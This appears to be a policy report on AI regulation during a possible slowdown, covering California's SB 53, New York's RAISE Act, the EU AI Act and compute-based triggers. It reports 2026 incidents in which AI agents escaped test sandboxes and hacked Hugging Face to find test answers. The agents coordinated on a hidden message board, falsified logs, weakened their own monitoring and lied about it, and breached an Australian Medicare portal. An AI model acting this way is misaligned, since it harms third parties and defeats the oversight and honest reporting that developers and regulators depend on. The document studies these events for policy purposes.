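| Limits on training compute | Little benefit | Weak, since smaller models do much of the harm | Strongest brake, highest cost | Easy in law, risky in practice | No, and can hide it |

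Evaluation capacity is the most useful measure overall. Government testers can download an open model without asking anyone, and they can run the same tests on each new private model to see whether progress has resumed. Incident reports are less informative about the trajectory, because a rise in incidents may only mean that more people are using AI. They also leave out much of what criminals do with models on their own computers.

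Transparency duties, such as those in the 2025 American state laws, require developers to publish information about their safety work. Winter and Bullock point out that public documents let academics and campaigners check a company's claims, while confidential reports to government can include trade secrets and sensitive details. An official looking for hidden progress during a lull would learn more from the confidential reports.

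The value of protecting model weights depends heavily on how good open models are. A company that finds an unreleased model dangerous can hold it back, but this achieves nothing if a foreign government has already stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock therefore want voluntary federal security standards, with compliance as a condition of government grants and contracts. In "Open Frontier", thieves have much less reason to steal a private model, because they can download one almost as good. In "Take-Off", the leading system may have tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer, so good security could protect against the model as well as spies.

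Licensing and training limits do worst in "Open Frontier", where Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese systems and businesses prefer models that need less computing. Training limits can also cause a slowdown themselves, and lifting them after a long pause is risky.

Still, a government that adopts only low-regret measures would be poorly protected in "Take-Off". In that scenario, companies and governments dismiss warnings because they are racing, and the AI deceives the people who examine it. Better reports and tests might not be enough. Anyone who thinks this scenario is fairly likely has reason to want training limits despite their drawbacks, or at least rules that would impose those limits under specified conditions.

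### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their own programme "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid strict rules for now while rapidly building the ability to regulate well later. Their case has four assumptions:

- AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution might arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
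- A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

In a shorter version, Bullock (2026) extends the ten years to about fifteen and argues that even a "small chance" of such AI is enough.

The programme includes stronger protection for whistleblowers, as well as transparency and reporting duties followed by independent audits. Agencies and allied governments would set up secure ways to share information. Governments would test models, help companies protect model weights, hire more experts, and perhaps keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Regulators could update legal definitions without a new statute. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to leave state AI laws alone until it decides on a federal approach. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year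 ban on enforcing such laws.

They are willing to accept a 95% chance of wasting public money, but they don't extend that tolerance to rules that slow innovation. They would also use an almost unlimited amount of political capital, which is harder to defend because a rich country that can fund ten testing programmes may not be able to pass ten AI laws.

Winter and Bullock concede that a clear plateau would make most of the programme redundant, but a plateau may take a long time to become clear. In the earlier example, an analyst needed almost nine years without progress to be 95% sure of a lasting plateau. A government that waited for that much certainty would keep funding the programme for most of a decade. They give no test for deciding when the programme has become redundant, so a government that adopted it would have to write one.

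They also overstate how much people agree. They write that "no one really seems to disagree", at least in public, about investing more in testing, and that most people involved will, if pressed, support better government hiring. But they admit that Congress has treated bills to create a federal testing regime as political gestures with no serious chance of passing. People can sincerely support testing and still refuse to fund it or make it compulsory. Not everyone accepts that oversight is inevitable, either, since some libertarians would rely on existing laws and voluntary standards.

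People who agree to build capacity also postpone the argument about using it. Bullock acknowledges that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. During a slowdown, that could easily become a disagreement about whether the capacity is still worth having.

### A registry of planned responses

Preparedness also includes knowing what other organisations will do in a crisis. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and leave the response to improvisation. For example, a company might know when it would stop a release, but not what its cloud provider or the government would do if a model had already escaped.

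Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

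The registry would suit an AI slowdown, although none of Mengesha's examples is one. The authority could ask each organisation what it would do if no leading company released a better model for a year. A company might answer that it would halve its testing staff but return it to full size within three months of a specified improvement. If every company planned to make the same cuts and rehire from the same small group of experts, officials could see the problem in advance.

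A basic version of the registry would be cheap and easy to end. Mengesha thinks it needs only a set of scenarios, a reviewing body, regular exercises and organisations willing to take part. Getting organisations to take part would be the hardest of these. Mengesha recognises that companies often prefer to keep their intentions vague to help them bargain with regulators and competitors, and that some may file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out. Bonds and rewards would help, but a government would first need enough support to introduce them. Officials would also learn very little from the registry about whether progress had resumed, so it could complement a testing team but not replace one.

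### What two opposed groups agreed on

The strongest evidence of agreement is a joint essay by two groups that expect very different futures, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. One group wrote *AI 2027*, which argues that AI will probably automate AI research and then far surpass human abilities, perhaps within a decade. The other group, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did.

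They agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and that whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need better legal protection. They wanted governments to build technical expertise and watch for rapid AI progress in secret. They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Much of this overlaps with radical optionality, and most of it would still be useful if AI progress plateaued.

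The joint essay takes no position on licensing or limits on training compute, the two measures in the table that depend most on which future arrives. The groups also disagree about how far to prepare for distant dangers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the view, which it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, that society should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions". Both groups can support a government testing team while disagreeing about its size, what it should test and what should happen when a model fails.

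Their agreement may also have weakened since they wrote the essay. At the time, their forecasts for the next few years overlapped, and both expected that AI would not work alone for long periods until it could do virtually everything people can. A year later, the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week.

The two groups disagree sharply about how fast AI will progress but much less about whether governments should oversee it. The essay therefore shows that people with opposite forecasts can support the same measures. During a slowdown, however, a government would have to persuade companies facing new duties and politicians who oppose regulation on principle, and the essay does not show that either would accept the measures.

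## How do the transparency and incident-reporting laws of 2025 work, and what have they shown?

Laws in California, New York and the EU require the largest AI developers to explain how they manage serious risks and to report serious incidents to a public authority. California's law has been in force for almost a year. In the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, but state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. The public learned about that incident and others like it from the companies involved, a victim and journalists.

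### What each law requires

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
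| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives these developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

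Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of the risks they found and say how far outsiders were involved in the assessment. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would still have to report incidents, but SB 53 allows fines only for the large developers.

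The fines are tiny for the biggest companies. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in just over ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Hochul thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed in March 2026, bring the act closer to California's SB 53. Both laws put the heaviest duties on large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original maximum fines were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts.

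New York kept its much shorter deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls a marked departure from California's law. PYMNTS expects the new office to examine companies' documents closely, because the department has a reputation for tough cybersecurity inspections. None of this has been tested, because the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

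The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

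Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

### Reports on models used inside companies

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. They could help officials recognise when an apparent plateau is false, because a company that has stopped releasing better models may still be using them internally.

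The summaries would often arrive too late to help with a short lull. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published its results. If Anthropic filed a summary every three months, the chance that one would fall due in those six weeks was about 46% (42 days out of 91). If none did, officials would have learned about the model from the news. The summaries are more useful in a longer lull. If no company released a better model for a year, the office would receive about four from each large developer.

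The bigger problem is that few people can read the summaries. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents.

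There are good reasons for secrecy, since a description of how a model evades its developer's controls could help a rival or a criminal. But SB 53 expressly allows the state to share incident reports and employees' reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and has no similar provision for the summaries. The annual reports that the state must produce on incidents and whistleblowers don't cover the summaries either. A legislator deciding whether to cut an AI safety budget might therefore never learn that the state already had evidence of continuing progress.

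The law doesn't require anyone to read the summaries. The office must review developers' incident reports, but its only duties for the summaries are to provide a way to submit them and to keep them secure.

### Who can blow the whistle

An employee who sees a danger that the company hasn't reported can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone senior inside the company. SB 53 bars the company from retaliating if the employee reasonably believes that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee every month. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

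These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The legislature also removed contractors from coverage. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, so "illusion" is too strong. But that law is about illegal conduct. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a dangerous but legal use of an internal model would have much weaker protection, even though engineers are often the first to know what a new model can do.

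### What the first year has shown

The public doesn't know how many incident reports California has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to an online portal for reporting incidents, but gives no figures. The office's annual reports begin in January 2027 and will contain only anonymous, combined information. If the first one records no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing happened, nothing met the law's definition of an incident, or companies failed to report.

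Legislators also don't know whether companies are complying. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Her remark is not evidence that companies are breaking the law.

The published frameworks are easier to check, and they led to an early dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model that good at hacking. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own, so a case like this depends on what the company promised and how clearly it worded the promise.

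A company can also change the promises in its framework, but if the change is significant, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 usefully makes such changes visible, but it does little to prevent them.

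### Did the incidents of 2026 meet the legal definitions?

#### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off their usual safety filters and put them in an isolated network whose only link to the outside was a service that fetches software packages. KQED reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that it might be storing the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

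About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local's account of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Some agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident:

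- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

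The hack clearly falls outside the first three. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt and there is no sign of a billion dollars in damage.

The state's conclusion is less convincing for the fourth kind, which requires no harm. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reports that this rules out the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of the developer, so falsifying logs could well count as deception that the exclusion doesn't cover. The state would then have to decide whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define how large an increase is material.

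The exclusion is much better suited to an incident that April. A researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system, and it did, then reached the wider internet. Companies need to run tests like that, and might run fewer if they had to report an emergency every time a model succeeded.

Legislators had narrowed the definition by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the committee's analysis. Without that change, the loss of control might have met the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the hack. Wiener is not neutral, and he was running for Congress at the time, but SB 1047 would also have required outside audits, which might have given the state another way to learn about the hack.

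Eight members of Congress opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because they thought its concerns were "hypothetical". They were right that no model could yet do what the bill was meant to prevent, but within two years one could. Someone who decides during a plateau that a law is unnecessary because current models are harmless could make the same mistake.

#### OpenAI's other incidents

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, or cases at Anthropic and Meta in which AI gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

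Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October come closer to California's definition. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. Neither case was a test of deception. The agents might have honestly misread their instructions when they weakened the monitoring, but the false denial is harder to excuse. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. Whether OpenAI had to report these cases depends on how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe, which the company itself judges first.

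#### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

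If the direct effects were minor, the breach was not a critical safety incident under California law unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much greater danger. Even then, the 15-day deadline would have run from when OpenAI discovered the breach, so the September disclosure might have been on time if OpenAI had only just found out.

A wider definition would not have helped Australia much, because none of these laws requires a company to warn a foreign government. California can pass an incident report to the federal government and its own agencies, but SB 53 doesn't mention other countries. Australia would have relied on American officials to read the report, recognise its importance and warn the Australian government. A duty to notify the victim would have been far more useful.

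#### The European inquiries

The EU's rules fit these incidents better. A company that has signed the code of practice should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face could well qualify, and the hijacking of the German website might too, depending on how serious it was.

The main obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the companies' tests outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). OpenAI named two models that took part in the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased one and GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the American government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July and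 part of the testing may have taken place after it went on sale.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. These could settle how far the research exemption goes. A practical advantage of the EU's system is that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself instead of relying on what companies choose to report.

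The investigators at METR and Redwood Research had no such powers. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report is valuable evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI broke any rules. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general and the only official who can sue under SB 53, has announced an investigation of the hack.

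### California's attempt to close the gaps

In August, OpenAI said California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). The company had opposed the law, according to Constantin (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

The following month, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared that they would add a separate Californian regime before national and international standards were ready. Neither law will produce results soon. Newsom has told officials to speed up work on both, but the register isn't due until January 2029.

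Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September. It asked for advice on extending the definition of a critical safety incident to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and on whether independent organisations should check companies' safety reports and work inside their laboratories. The state published its recommendations two months later. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include wider incident reporting, safety standards written by the state, mandatory outside testing, and powers to shut down a dangerous model and to limit AI that designs its own successors.

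The legislature would have to turn most of these proposals into law. The new reporting rule would probably be a low-regret measure. The shutdown and development powers have much the same strengths and drawbacks as licensing and training limits.

### Has federal pre-emption changed anything?

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The planned methods included lawsuits and cuts to states' broadband funding.

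But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not overridden these laws. In August 2026, KPMG still considered a successful challenge possible but uncertain. Newsom stated in a September order that no federal action was coming. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and New York's law will take effect in January unless a court or Congress intervenes.

The federal government still prefers to leave more oversight to the companies. In late September, while Newsom considered the year's last AI bills, leading AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless describes an emerging consensus among states and other countries that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them.

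Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This exception could become a significant gap if federal contracts restricted what developers could tell the state, although there is no public evidence that any do.

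### Are these laws neutral about future progress?

Supporters often recommend reporting laws because they don't depend on a forecast. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments can do harm by acting too early or too late. Better evidence helps with both problems. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as a source of information for later policy.

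A company can report what its model did last week whether AI is about to stall or accelerate, but the amount of information still depends on how fast AI is advancing. In California, developers publish a new risk summary only when they release a new or substantially changed model, so the public would hear less from them during a lull. The main regular source of new information would then be the confidential summaries of internal risk, which the fewest people can see.

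Legislators also based the definition of an incident on a guess about the future, setting the reporting thresholds for catastrophes that more capable models might cause. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met those thresholds when SB 53 passed. If AI had stopped improving in 2025, the state might have received almost no incident reports, and some legislators would probably have called the system a waste of money. AI kept improving, but the first serious incidents fell below the thresholds.

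Someone also has to act on the reports. In an earlier example, a reporting duty that averted 5% of the loss was worth keeping if progress had at least a 10% chance of resuming. If the definition leaves out half the incidents that matter and officials ignore half the reports they get, the duty averts only 1.25% of the loss, and it is worth keeping only if that chance is at least 40%.

California could avoid much of that loss without adding to companies' paperwork. The state could require the emergency office to read the summaries of internal risk, allow the office to ask companies follow-up questions, and have it tell a few legislators confidentially whether companies' internal models seem to be becoming more capable than the ones they sell.

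## Can laws be written to tighten or lapse as AI progress changes?

Legislators can write laws that adjust to AI progress, but those written so far adjust badly. Most apply to models based on how much computing power developers used to train them, and developers now train some leading models with less than California's law requires for coverage. Laws with an expiry date may come up for renewal during a lull, when legislators are least inclined to renew them.

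A *trigger* is a condition in a law or policy that, once met, starts or ends a duty. For example, a law might require outside testing only after some model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help. A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A scheduled review is milder. It requires officials to reconsider the law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever they conclude.

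| Design | Lasting plateau | Temporary slowdown | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent duty | Costs continue until repeal | Already in force when progress resumes | In force, but may be too weak |
| Trigger | Stays dormant at little cost | Switches on if the measurement is right | Switches on, perhaps too late |
| Sunset clause | Ends the law unless legislators renew it | May end the law just before progress resumes | Forces an update, possibly years late |
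| Scheduled review | Costs continue until legislators act | Stays in force | Produces advice that legislators can ignore |

A trigger is only as good as its chance of working. In the original decision table, keeping preparedness for two years cost 2 and being caught without it cost 20. Suppose a dormant law costs 0.2 over the same period, mostly for the people who watch for the condition. If progress resumes and the trigger works, switching on the safeguards costs another 1 and averts 60% of the loss. If r is the chance that the trigger works and p is the chance that progress resumes, the expected cost is

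0.2 + p(20 − 11r).

With a perfectly reliable trigger, the dormant law is the best choice when p is between about 2% and 20%. The government should keep the safeguards running above that range and drop them below it. If the trigger works only half the time, the range shrinks to 4% to 12%. If it works less than about 18% of the time, a dormant law is never the best choice.

Legislators also have to decide whether to measure how capable AI is or how fast it is improving. American unemployment insurance shows the risk of measuring the rate of change. One programme pays extra weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment rate is high and at least a fifth above its average for the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so states stood to lose the extra payments while people still needed them. Congress then let states use a three-year average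 instead. A safeguard tied to the growth of AI capability would likewise switch off during a plateau, even if the models already on sale could do serious harm.

### Thresholds based on computing and cost

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough for the heavier duties, and the Commission can impose those duties on a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new statute. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and gives officials no comparable power.

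Training compute is a useful trigger because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start, so a law can apply while they are still training the model. But developers keep getting more ability from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and after about 15 months it takes fewer than even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

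Cheaper chips cause the opposite error by letting smaller companies reach a fixed compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

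A rough calculation partly supports Sacks. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. If computing prices halve every two years, the cost falls to $3.5 million after four. Many start-ups could afford that, although most of Silicon Valley does not train large models. A fixed threshold can therefore burden companies far behind the frontier while missing strong models from leading companies.

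SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, tried to protect small companies by adding a cost test. It would have covered a new model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed.

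That minimum would have made the bill weaker every year. At the rental price above, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and two years later it would buy twice as many. A model would have needed increasing amounts of computing to reach the minimum, while developers needed less to achieve the same result.

### What Anthropic's disclosure means for California

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training. California's SB 53 also counts post-training, so Anthropic's figure can be compared with the law's threshold.

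According to the text in AGORA, nearly all of the law's duties apply only to "frontier models", those above the law's threshold. For a model below it, Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report or send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The law encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. Even the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only frontier models. An employee who warned of a catastrophe from a smaller model could lose the law's protection, because the law defines catastrophic risk as something a frontier model causes.

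Anthropic is probably still covered, because a company counts as a frontier developer if it has ever trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10²⁶ operations, while several earlier Opus models used less. If he is right, the state can demand a report on Fable 5 but not on Opus 4.6, which was among the most capable models in the world when it came out.

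One clause might bring some of these models back under the law, because it adds the computing from a developer's further training of a "preceding foundation model" to that of the original training run. If Anthropic made several Opus models by training the same base further, the state could argue that their computing should be added together. But the clause does not mention the computing a company uses to generate training data for a smaller model with a larger one. The EU's act expressly counts this, so its threshold is harder to avoid as well as lower.

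The gap has probably done the public little harm so far, because Anthropic publishes long reports on its main models anyway, but it would matter more in a slowdown. A company short of money might stop publishing voluntarily and also train smaller models, which would end its legal duties at the same time. An official who saw fewer reports could easily take that as a sign of a plateau. backslashN argues more broadly that the disclosure is bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since developers outside those clusters may soon be able to build dangerous systems.

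California's legislature declared in SB 53 that the law should "track the frontier", and that models behind the frontier might one day need further legislation. An earlier version would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered model, according to the bill history on CalMatters' Digital Democracy website. The final law only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for these recommendations. The legislature can ignore them, but the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

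The department's instructions make it harder to recommend a better trigger, because it has to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that tell companies before training whether the law will cover them. These aims are sensible, but they favour thresholds based on computing power over those based on capability, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The department could address this by recommending a lower computing threshold, with a power to add particular models once tests show they are dangerous.

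### Whether company thresholds bind

AI companies have used capability triggers for years in their own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers name in advance the abilities that would create intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training make and use a biological weapon. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The developer then considers the result when deciding whether to keep developing the model and whether to release it.

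Testing a model's capabilities measures danger far more directly than counting operations does, but the company controls both the test and what happens as a result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 called for development to halt at its "Critical" level of cyber capability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since given that rating to two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and released the second in mid-November 2026.

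Britain's AI Security Institute found both models deserved the rating. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reported that each model took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards, so the result shows how dangerous the models could be but not how well OpenAI had protected the versions it sold.

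OpenAI deserves some credit for declaring that its models had crossed the threshold, since a company that wanted to avoid trouble could have found reasons to rate them lower. But a policy that allows release once safeguards are adequate, and lets the company judge whether they are, may never prevent a release. OpenAI was able to sell a model that had reached the highest level on the scale, though this doesn't prove that it broke its promise.

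In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited that decision in a statement calling the company unsafe, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The same month, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's decision to release that model with its third level of safeguards, but warned that the process behind such decisions "is breaking down" and was not on track to give the right answer for Opus 5.

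A company has a respectable reason to drop a promise to pause alone. It would bear the whole burden, while its rivals carry on and may build the same dangerous system a few months later. This is an argument for making the promise conditional on what rivals do, or for putting it in a law that covers everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on pre-training loss, but these would only partly solve the problem. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt the limits individually, so any of them could later withdraw, as Anthropic did.

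### Who does the measuring

| Trigger | When the result is known | Usual measurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Developer | Better methods need less of it |
| Training cost | Before training | Developer | Cheaper chips and better methods |
| Pre-training loss | During training | Developer | Leaves out later training |
| Capability tests | After training | Developer, sometimes with outsiders | Slow, and open to dispute |

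Companies usually do the measuring themselves. According to the California Assembly, SB 1047 would have used the cost of training "as reasonably assessed by the developer". SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check its computing figures. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable while staying within a limit on loss, and the limit would encourage it to do so.

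People often change their behaviour to stay below legal thresholds. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that French companies cluster just below 50 employees because stricter labour rules start at 50. An AI developer could similarly stop training just short of a threshold, or train a small model on the answers of a large one that it never releases. Neither requires lying, which makes the behaviour hard to punish.

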